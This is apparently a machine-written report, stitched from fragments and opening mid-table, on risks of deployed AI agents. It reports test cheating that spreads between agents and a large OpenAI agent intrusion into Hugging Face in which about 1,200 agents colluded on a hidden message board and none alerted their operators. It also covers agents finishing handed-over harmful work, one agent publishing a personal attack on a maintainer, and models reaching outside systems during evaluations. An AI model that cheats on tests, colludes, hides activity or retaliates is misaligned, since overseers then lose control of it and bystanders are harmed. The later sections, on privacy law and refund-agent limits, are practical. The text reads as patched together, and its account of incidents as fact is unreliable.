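| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
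| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| With a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied by model. In a later experiment, the share of agents on the same model that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in view to 96% with one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

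Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, and that the record also shows the agent a method that works. Both probably contribute to the copying. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record used it. Bad work may therefore still spread if a company rejects it but leaves it where other agents can read it.

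Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on a second one with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove most of the effect.

### Spread through networks of 256 agents

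Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

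Most of the early cheats must have started independently of the planted cheater. It had only six neighbours, and 11% of the 191 agents in each network that Vaid hadn't planted is about 21. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one cause. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. The task may also explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%, because a problem that makes one agent likely to cheat probably does the same to its neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence that agents copy each other.

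Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread, holding cheating at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Warnings worked less well once the record had accepted the cheat. In a team experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the record hadn't labelled the cheat. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warnings may have worked so well partly because agents had them from the start.

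### How far this carries to real deployments

Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and four fifths of the agents ran on one model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence from a real incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined quickly. None of the 1,200 alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

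In this case, nobody planted the first misconduct, and the agents were attacking a real company. But the 90% isn't comparable with Vaid's 94%, because these agents were already inclined to break rules. They usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Vaid's faulty test also made honest success impossible. Together, the two cases suggest that misconduct spreads easily among agents that can't succeed honestly and can see how others got around the problem.

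Agents may also continue harmful work they would rarely start. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents on four model set-ups 20 tasks each. On the normal versions of these tasks, agents did harm in at most one task in 20. When they took over another agent's half-finished harmful work, they did harm in 40% to 95% of tasks, more often than when a user asked for the harm directly. The researchers used a modified language model to generate the harmful work and tested only one handover, so the experiment doesn't show a fault spreading by itself.

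A refund agent can usually finish its job honestly, so the shop's ordinary tickets look more like Vaid's second problem, on which no agent cheated. The risk rises if the shop sets a target that agents can't meet, such as closing every ticket within a minute, and automatically marks closed tickets as successes. An agent that closes tickets unread would then leave "successful" examples for the other forty-nine. The shop can't predict from Vaid's percentages how many would copy it, but the percentages are a good reason to test agents in groups as well as individually.

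### Attackers who use agents

Attackers can also use agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and that a few of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

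Security researchers disputed how automated the campaign was. Anthropic had published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account, and the attackers had relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic itself said Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found, so people had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure also depends on what counts as work. Six human decisions are a tiny share of several thousand requests, but they may include choosing the target and what to steal. Defenders may learn more from how much human time each campaign needs. If each decision takes ten minutes, one person could direct eight campaigns in an eight-hour day.

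The Hugging Face attack has since shown that agents can do most of the work of a complex attack. OpenAI's agents carried out that intrusion over several days without a person directing them. This doesn't show how much Claude did in 2025, and OpenAI's agents had far more computing power than most criminals can afford.

Ordinary companies are more likely to face familiar kinds of attack that come faster and more often. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) reviews government and industry reports and concludes that agents mainly reduce the time, skill and money each stage of an attack requires. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make intrusions more effective and more frequent through 2027. OpenAI's misuse reports likewise describe attackers speeding up old methods more than inventing new ones. Koch expects smaller firms to suffer because cheap,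 automated preparation makes them worth attacking individually. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face attack, more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find software flaws before attackers do. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's latest model is better at this than its predecessor. Anthropic tries to give defenders an advantage by releasing the model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, while organisations doing approved security work can apply for Mythos. This advantage lasts only while attackers lack a comparable model without safeguards.

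Finding a software flaw protects a company only once it installs the fix. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install updates, and attackers need 20 days after a flaw becomes public to exploit it. The company is exposed for 10 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure grows to 28 days. If the company also uses agents and halves its installation time to 15 days, it is still exposed for 13 days, which is longer than before either side used agents. It would have to install updates within 12 days to bring the exposure back to 10.

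Agents can also speed up the response to an attack. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that react to a suspicious event by collecting more logs, checking related accounts and starting to contain the damage within moments. Such an agent needs permission to cut off accounts or machines, so an attacker who hijacks it could use that permission to shut down the company's systems.

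Investigators also cannot take an agent's findings on trust. The outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand agent transcripts, which it relied heavily on AI to read. Axios reports that the AI sometimes missed evidence or was confidently wrong. Several copies of one model checking the same evidence may all miss the same thing, so their agreement is weaker support for a finding than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

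## Personal data and published content at high volume

An agent can misuse personal data while doing the job its owner gave it. For example, a customer might tell a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and add, "Please don't collect it on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, because I have dialysis." The shop needs to know about the crack and which days to avoid, but not about the dialysis.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar UK law limit what the shop may do with this message. Both cover personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, and give extra protection to "special category" data such as health information. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for complying. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out in *Data protection and privacy risks*,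 part of a January 2026 report on agents, that agents are not legal entities. The shop therefore can't blame its agent for a breach.

### From the mailbox to the log

An agent with access to a whole mailbox strains purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. While handling a customer's refund request, the agent can also read job applications and staff sick notes, and may use them if they seem to help. The ICO warns that organisations may state purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. A purpose such as "improving customer service" would tell customers almost nothing about how their data will be used, because it permits almost any use.

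The agent may then save the remark in its long-term memory, which persists between tasks. This strains data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may process only the personal data its purpose requires. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), discusses a customer service agent that stores old complaints so it can answer new ones better. The AEPD asks whether the agent needs past customers' personal data to do this. Here it doesn't, because it could save the note "offer a choice of collection days", which is just as useful and describes nobody. If the shop keeps all customers' cases in one shared memory, a later customer might also get the agent to reveal the remark.

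To book the collection, the agent sends details to the courier's software. The courier needs the address and the days, but if its form has a notes box, the agent may paste in the whole message. In a similar example from the AEPD, a company that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list can download the list or ask the organiser for a yes or no. If an agent downloads a list of 200 guests separately for each of fifty employees, it processes 10,000 entries to answer fifty questions.

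The remark also goes to the company that runs the language model, and then into the log. The model rereads the whole record before each step, so the customer's message is part of seven requests during a refund that takes seven calls. A log that stores each request in full holds seven copies of the message.

The customer might then ask the shop for a copy of everything it holds about them, and ask it to delete the remark. The GDPR gives people both rights, with exceptions. Deleting the email does not remove the copies in the agent's memory, the courier's system, the model company's records and the log. If a subagent booked the collection, it may have shut down by then, and the ICO warns that short-lived agents make oversight harder for an organisation's data protection officer.

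Correcting mistakes can be harder still. The ICO describes an agent that helps a lettings company judge whether a tenant will be reliable. If the agent draws on many sources and one contains a mistake, someone has to find that source and every conclusion the agent drew from it.

### When an agent decides about a person

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to the AEPD, an effect is significant if it could seriously change a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude or discriminate against them. Refusing a 45-euro refund probably doesn't qualify, but closing someone's account for suspected fraud and warning other shops about them might. If the agents wrongly did this to one customer in a thousand, they would harm about 41 people a night.

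The shop could have a supervisor confirm each closure, but European regulators said in 2017 guidance that routinely applying the software's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. An overloaded reviewer is therefore a legal problem as well as a security one. If the supervisor has ten seconds per case and approves nearly everything, the shop may still be making automated decisions.

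The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these limits. Companies can now make most such decisions automatically if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on special category data, so an agent that took the dialysis into account could make an otherwise permitted decision unlawful. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* says the regulator planned to consult on guidance about the new rules during 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on advertising, describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as still forthcoming.

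### What harmless records reveal together

An agent might also work out that the customer has dialysis without reading the remark. One record shows an order for a low-potassium cookbook, another shows that the customer never accepts deliveries on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and a third shows a request to send a parcel to a hospital. Together, these records strongly suggest an illness that none of them reveals alone.

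Combining records can also identify people whose names the shop has removed. If N people are in a database and a share p of them matches each detail, the expected number who match three unrelated details is

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

Suppose the shop has 500,000 customers. One in 200 lives in a given postcode area, one in 60 was born in a given year, and one in 500 bought a kettle in a given week. If these details were independent, an average of 0.08 other customers would match all three, so the details would single out about 92% of customers. Real details are seldom fully independent, but it is well established that a few of them together can identify many people. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%.

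A clerk who spent five minutes on each customer would need about 24 years of full-time work to check all 500,000 histories for signs of illness. The refund fleet, at three calls per customer, could finish in 42 hours with the same permissions.

The ICO warns that agents can quickly infer new personal data, including health data that nobody gave the organisation. The shop would need a legal basis for holding these inferences and would have to keep them accurate. An agent can also guess wrong and pass its guess to other agents as fact, so several systems could record a healthy customer as a dialysis patient.

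Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that agents challenge the distinction between personal and non-personal data on which privacy law depends. In the example, the cookbook order was always personal data because it belonged to a named customer. The distinction is less clear for the records without names, because whether they identify anyone depends on what other data an agent can access. An organisation therefore can't judge how sensitive a table is by looking at that table alone.

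### Logs kept for security

A detailed log of the refund fleet would soon be one of the shop's largest stores of personal data, and a thief who obtained it could read customers' messages without access to the mailbox. At seven copies per refund, one night's log would hold 288,000 copies of 41,000 messages. If the shop kept it for thirty days and one message in a hundred mentioned the customer's health, the log would contain about 86,000 copies of such remarks.

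The AEPD calls logs a kind of shadow memory. It is especially concerned about components that several tasks share. If the shop uses one language model for refunds, recruitment and sick leave, the model's log brings together personal data that the shop may have separated everywhere else. The log also records what employees typed, which the shop could use to monitor them.

The AEPD suggests that a shared model should log only where each request came from and what type it was. Each task would keep the contents of its requests in its own log, with its own deletion date. If log entries point to a single stored copy of each message, staff can delete the message in one place. Once the shop no longer needs the full text, it could keep only times, tools and amounts.

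### A leak, and a rule that would have prevented it

Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) describes about a dozen potentially dangerous actions by agents, from deleting an email inbox to sharing personal information. It discusses *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers gave agents email accounts and tried to misuse them. In one case, an agent refused to give an outsider the Social Security number in its owner's email. When the outsider asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number included.

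The leak happened in a test by researchers looking for weaknesses, but it shows that checking a request can miss sensitive information in the answer. Software that scanned outgoing messages for social security numbers would probably have stopped this leak, but a remark about dialysis has no fixed format to scan for.

The AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum. An agent may do at most two of the following without supervision: process material from uncontrolled sources, access sensitive information, and take actions automatically. The agent in the test did all three, and so does the refund agent, which reads strangers' messages, opens customer records and sends money and email.

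The shop could comply by dividing the work. One program would read the message and pass on only an order number, a type of damage from a fixed list, and the possible collection days. The agent that pays refunds would never see the message or its remark about dialysis. But unusual complaints wouldn't fit the list and would have to go to a person.

### What data protection authorities have said in 2026

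Regulators agree that existing law applies to agents. In October, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Regulators have said less about how to comply. The ICO's January report is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

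The ICO was still collecting evidence this autumn. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its questions covered security, logging and who counts as the controller, and that the answers will inform a statutory code. The question about controllers matters because a single agent may depend on a model company, a tool supplier and the business that uses them. The ICO lists unclear responsibility along this chain among the new risks.

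Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, has gone further on at least one issue. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the Commission says several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents could read. The Commission considers such training unlawful under the GDPR, and the companies have now committed not to do it.

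Agents also affect the privacy of people who write to their users. If a user connects a mailbox with messages from 800 people, only the user has agreed. The senders probably don't know, so they can't object. The commitments on training do little to solve this problem, because the agent still reads the messages. Ireland's Data Protection Commission expects more cases involving agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

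Other authorities have focused on security. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that the Dutch regulator warned people in February not to use OpenClaw or similar systems. OpenClaw is free software for running a personal agent, and users typically give it full access to their computer, email and files. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has raised similar concerns, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026).

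*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a July 2026 draft from the European Data Protection Board, covers companies that collect web pages to train AI. It recommends precise criteria for what to collect and filters for what to leave out. It doesn't cover agents that read pages to complete a user's task, so companies running them have to work out how far the same measures apply.

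The AEPD also sees benefits for privacy. An agent can process a sensitive file without any employee reading it, or remove unneeded names before passing a document on. Agents could also search an organisation's systems for every copy of a customer's data, which would make access requests cheaper to answer, but they would need access to all those systems.

### When writing costs less than reading

Agents also produce text for other people to read. Editors, moderators and complaints offices have long relied on writing being slower than reading. If a complaint takes an hour to write and ten minutes to assess, one official can keep up with six people writing full time. An agent that writes one complaint a minute creates enough work for ten officials.

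Forum moderators face the same problem as the overloaded refund reviewer. If agents raise the number of daily posts to 200,000 and one in a thousand is harmful, there will be 200 harmful posts a day. Moderators who can read only 10,000 posts a day will miss about 190 of them.

Automatic filters help with posts that are harmful by themselves, but not with posts that are harmful only in bulk. A thousand polite, plausible and differently worded hotel reviews can each pass a check for abuse or copied text. Only comparing them would show that they praise the same hotel for the same reasons in the same week. Software can group similar texts quickly, but it would also group legitimate near-duplicates, such as template letters that people sign and send to their member of parliament.

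In 2017, before AI agents existed, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million with automated software. Language models make such campaigns harder to spot because they can word every comment differently.

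Agents can quickly produce a large volume of posts for moderators to read. According to Krebs on Security (2026), more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, in less than a week and posted over 100,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, seven full-time moderators would need a week to read them all, even though there was only about one message for every fifteen registered agents. If each agent had posted once a day, reading every message at that pace would have required about 730 full-time moderators.

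### The backlog of software flaws

Software flaws found by AI are a rare case with published counts. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses AI to look for security flaws in other people's software, reports them to the maintainers and keeps a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total was marked as fixed.

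The count shows that flaws were being found much faster than fixes were being recorded, but it doesn't show that maintainers ignored the other 96%. Some reports may have been only days old, and some flaws may have been fixed before anyone updated the ledger. The count also doesn't show how the reports were distributed, which matters because a large company can handle fifty reports more easily than a volunteer can handle five.

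Accurate AI-written reports can take even more time to handle than false ones, which are the subject of many complaints. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to reject a false report, and four hours to confirm a real flaw, fix it, test the fix and release it. A hundred false reports would take about 33 hours, and a hundred accurate ones would take 400. At four hours each, the 4,866 reported flaws would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work.

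The maintainer can't discard accurate reports, because attackers may find the same flaws. Finders commonly publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. Slowing down the reports would relieve the maintainer but leave users exposed to flaws that somebody already knows about. Sending a tested fix with each report would help more. If that cut the maintainer's work to an hour per report, the backlog would still take almost three years of full-time work, but that work would make the software safer.

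### An agent that attacked a volunteer

AI agents can also publicly attack maintainers who reject their code. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent had searched through his past contributions and personal information online to support its accusations.

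At the time, nobody outside could tell how far the agent's owner had directed it. An angry person could have written the same post, but it would have taken them an evening. If maintainers rejected a thousand submissions from agents and one agent in a hundred responded like this, ten people would be the subject of such a post. The example also involves both personal data and published content, since the agent turned scattered public records into a personal attack.

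### Limits, fees and identity checks

Recipients can limit how much each sender submits. A cap of five reports a week would hardly affect most people, but an agent would reach it in minutes. As with limits on traffic, a sender can get around the cap by opening many accounts. A cap also hurts legitimate bulk senders, such as a tenants' association that files forty complaints about the same building.

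A fee per message makes bulk sending expensive. At one cent each, someone who sends twenty messages a day pays 73 euros a year, while a spammer who sends a million pays 10,000 euros. If one recipient in 10,000 spends 50 euros, the spammer takes in 5,000 euros and loses money. At the same response rate, a fraudster who gets 500 euros from each victim takes in 50,000 euros and still profits. The fee would therefore stop cheap advertising but not serious fraud, and agents that tailor each message could raise the response rate enough to make even the advertising profitable.

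Fees are also hardest on people with little money. Few would think it fair to charge someone for reporting a broken lift in public housing. A deposit that senders get back if the message is genuine would be fairer, but it requires a bank account and trust in the recipient. Recipients could instead require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle, an idea that dates from 1992, but a puzzle that takes an old phone a minute would take a company's large servers almost no time.

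Recipients who pay for submissions can stop paying. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer program curl, ended its rewards for security reports after fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 had been genuine. Ending rewards removes the incentive to send guesses in bulk, but honest researchers also lose their pay.

Identity checks make it harder to open a thousand accounts, but they also shut out people without suitable documents and deter those with reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a dangerous product or someone escaping a violent partner. They also create another store of personal data. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a supplier. Identity checks don't show whether a report is worth reading, since a verified person can still have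 an agent send five hundred reports.

A combination of measures seems least harmful to ordinary people. A complaints office could accept a few messages from anyone, free and without proof of identity, and require only those who want to send many to pay a deposit or be a verified organisation. It could also group similar messages so that an official reads one example and sees how many people sent it. Some abuse would get through on free accounts, but a person with one complaint could still submit it.

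## What to settle before deployment

An organisation that wants to use agents has to decide which tasks to give them, how fast they may work and who can stop them. Governments and researchers published several guides to these decisions in 2026. The guides recommend mostly the same controls but give almost no figures, so each organisation has to work out its own.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries. In their guidance of May 2026, they divide the risks of agents into five kinds:

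- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration: the set-up is insecure, for example because nothing separates one agent's environment from the next.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: agents, tools and outside components depend on each other, so a fault in one brings down others.
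- Accountability: nobody can establish what caused an error. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each log may show only part of the decision.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

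An organisation should first give an agent limited access, for instance in an isolated environment, then increase its access and independence in steps. It should keep evaluating the agent to decide when to expand or reduce both. The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and credentials that expire when a job is complete. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person.

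People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes.

None of this advice specifies a number, so a firm could follow all of it with a limit of ten refunds a minute or ten thousand. The agencies also don't define "low-risk", and refunds are a borderline case. A 45-euro payment is small, but the agent has to read customer records, and the firm can't easily get the money back. On a strict reading of "low-risk", an agent could prepare a refund, but a person would have to pay it.

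### Singapore's framework and agents from outside

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asks organisations to weigh how bad an agent's mistake would be and how likely it is, but doesn't restrict agents to low-risk tasks. A mistake is worse when the agent has access to sensitive data or its actions are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely when the task is complex, or when the agent has more freedom to plan or is exposed to outside systems.

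One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that sells agents for business software and uses one for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

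Refunds are a borderline case here too. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes agents that ask for approval only above a set amount. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule agents, and refusing actions by default when no supervisor can be reached.

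Reid and colleagues, in their August report for the Australian government, start with who governs the interacting agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share rules, or nobody may be in charge. A firm no longer controls every agent in its refund system once a customer uses an agent to claim a refund. The firm can set terms for customers who log in, but it has no such agreement with an anonymous agent that writes to its support address. It should treat messages from both as untrusted.

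This is the only one of the three guides that recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, but it gives no number. Reid and colleagues stress that they don't prescribe specific controls, and they leave each organisation to choose its own according to its risks and costs.

### What the law requires

All three guides are advisory. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm that ignored published advice may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

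In the EU, the GDPR limits fully automated decisions, which is a good reason to let agents pay refunds but not close accounts for suspected fraud. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents and data protection, according to Inside Global Tech.

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't treat an ordinary refund agent as high-risk, but the Act's duties take effect in stages and differ between companies that build a system and companies that use one. A firm should therefore ask a lawyer which duties apply on its launch date, and ask again before giving the agents a new task.

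### A plan for 200 refund agents

Suppose a firm wants 200 agents to handle its customers' refunds. All of these inputs are assumed:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | 12,000 in an eight-hour day; the busiest hour has twice the average |
| Time an agent needs per refund | 4 minutes |
| Tool calls per refund | 7 |
| Average refund | 45 euros |
| Refunds over 100 euros, which need approval | 5% |
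| Reviewers | 3, with at most 40 decisions an hour each |
| Time from the start of a sudden fault to the last wrong payment | 15 minutes |
| Largest acceptable loss from such a fault | 30,000 euros |
| Daily cap on refunds | 600,000 euros |

At full volume, the agents make 84,000 tool calls a day and pay 50 refunds a minute in the busiest hour. The ticket system then receives 100 requests a minute, because the agents open and close a ticket for each refund. The order database, policy folder, customer record system, payment system and email system receive 50 each. Suppose load tests show that the customer record system is the slowest and has spare capacity for 60 requests a minute.

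A fault could push the fleet far beyond its normal pace. If all 200 agents called only the payment system, at 12 calls a minute each, they would send 2,400 payments a minute. At up to 100 euros each, 15 minutes of this could cost 3.6 million euros. To keep the loss below 30,000 euros, the payment system has to accept no more than

30,000 / (15 × 100) = 20 refunds a minute.

The calculation uses 100 euros instead of the average of 45 because a fault could raise every refund to the largest amount that needs no approval. The limit should also not allow bursts, since each refund above 20 a minute could add 100 euros to the loss.

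The table compares how much work each limit allows if the firm handles requests as they arrive.

| Limit | Refunds a minute in the busiest hour | Refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before a stop | 20 | 4,800 |
| Reviewers | 40 | 9,600 |
| Agents | 50 | 12,000 |
| Daily cap on refunds | 56 | 13,300 |
| Slowest connected system | 60 | 14,400 |

The acceptable loss is the tightest limit. It lets the firm assign its agents only 4,800 refunds a day, or 33,600 tool calls, which takes only 80 of the 200 agents even in the busiest hour. Staff continue to handle the other 7,200 requests. The firm should also lower the daily cap to about 240,000 euros, because 4,800 refunds normally cost 216,000 euros. If customers can wait for a quieter hour, the same limit of 20 a minute allows 9,600 refunds a day.

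The firm can also raise the limit by stopping faults faster. Suppose it takes eight of the 15 minutes to notice the fault and two to order a stop, and the agents' last credentials take up to five more to expire. Each credential can then last at most five minutes, just long enough for one refund, and could be restricted to a single order and a maximum of 100 euros. An IMDA case study describes a similar arrangement at the data company Terminal 3, whose payroll agent gets a new credential each month with a cap on the total transfer.

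If the payment system checks every payment against a list of cancelled credentials, the firm no longer has to wait for those credentials to expire. The stop then takes ten minutes, and the agents can handle 7,200 refunds a day. If a better alarm also cuts the time to notice a problem from eight minutes to four, the loss limit allows all 12,000. The reviewers' capacity then limits the agents to 9,600 refunds a day, and the firm needs a fourth reviewer to exceed that.

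Holding every payment for an hour might work better than any of this, because the firm could still cancel the wrong refunds.

None of these limits catches a slow fault. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, the firm makes 48 wrong payments a day and could lose 30,000 euros by the seventh day without triggering an alarm. Checking 300 randomly chosen refunds a week would give the firm a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment.

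### Checking that the limits exist

The plan works only if the limits are in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models reached other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all four tests. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August.

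According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left an internet connection open without either of them knowing. Checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner.

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also found misconfigurations in its internal test environments, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic now asks partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside it.

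The refund firm could easily make a similar mistake. If its test environment were connected to the live payment system, a load test at 50 refunds a minute would pay out 2,250 euros every minute. Telling the agents in their instructions that the payments are simulated wouldn't prevent this.

Before each test, a program should therefore try to reach the live payment system and the open internet from inside the agents' environment. Before launch and after every change, it should also try to pay 101 euros without approval, make a 21st payment within a minute and use an expired credential. If any attempt succeeds, the firm has found a missing limit at almost no cost. For the personal agent OpenClaw, IMDA similarly advises trying forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work.

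### Load tests and stop drills

In a load test, the firm sends more and more work through copies of its systems until something fails. It could replay old tickets at 20 refunds a minute, then 50, then 100, sending the payments to a dummy account. It should then slow one system down, make another return errors and take a third offline. Reid and colleagues also suggest corrupting intermediate results and giving agents contradictory answers, to see whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. The firm should keep measuring after the load drops, because repeated requests can prolong an overload. It should also check that no refund was paid twice.

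Testers should examine an agent's steps as well as the final result. IMDA describes a test by Google and Singaporean agencies in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. A tester who only checked whether the form was complete would have missed this.

A copy of the payment system may not behave like the real one, and the payment company may not allow a load test on its live service. The firm should therefore treat the limits it measures as estimates and leave some spare capacity.

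In a stop drill, the firm plants a harmless fault without warning the staff on duty. It could add tickets that lead agents to pay obviously wrong refunds to a dummy account, then measure the time until the payment system blocks the last refund. The drill should also check that subagents stop.

The firm should use this drill to decide whether to halt the rollout, because it measures the time that determines the first limit the agents would reach. If a drill takes longer than 15 minutes, the firm should stop adding agents and lower the payment limit. At 25 minutes, for example, the firm could allow only 12 refunds a minute, or 2,880 a day.

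A few successful drills are weak evidence that the firm can stop its agents in time. If one stop in five would take too long, the firm would still have a 51% chance of passing three drills in a row and an 11% chance of passing ten. It should hold some drills at night and some when the usual supervisor is away.

The firm also needs a plan for the work that piles up after it stops the agents. If a clerk takes six minutes per refund, the agents' 4,800 refunds a day would add 480 hours of work daily. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do work that agents have taken over, so clerks should keep handling some refunds of every kind.

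### What a small pilot misses

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced coding agents in stages. As IMDA reports, GovTech began in October 2025 with its own employees and low-risk systems, and didn't let the agents connect to outside tools through MCP. It used this period to build central logging and a controlled way to connect such tools. It is now extending access to developers at other government agencies, and plans to include outside contractors later.

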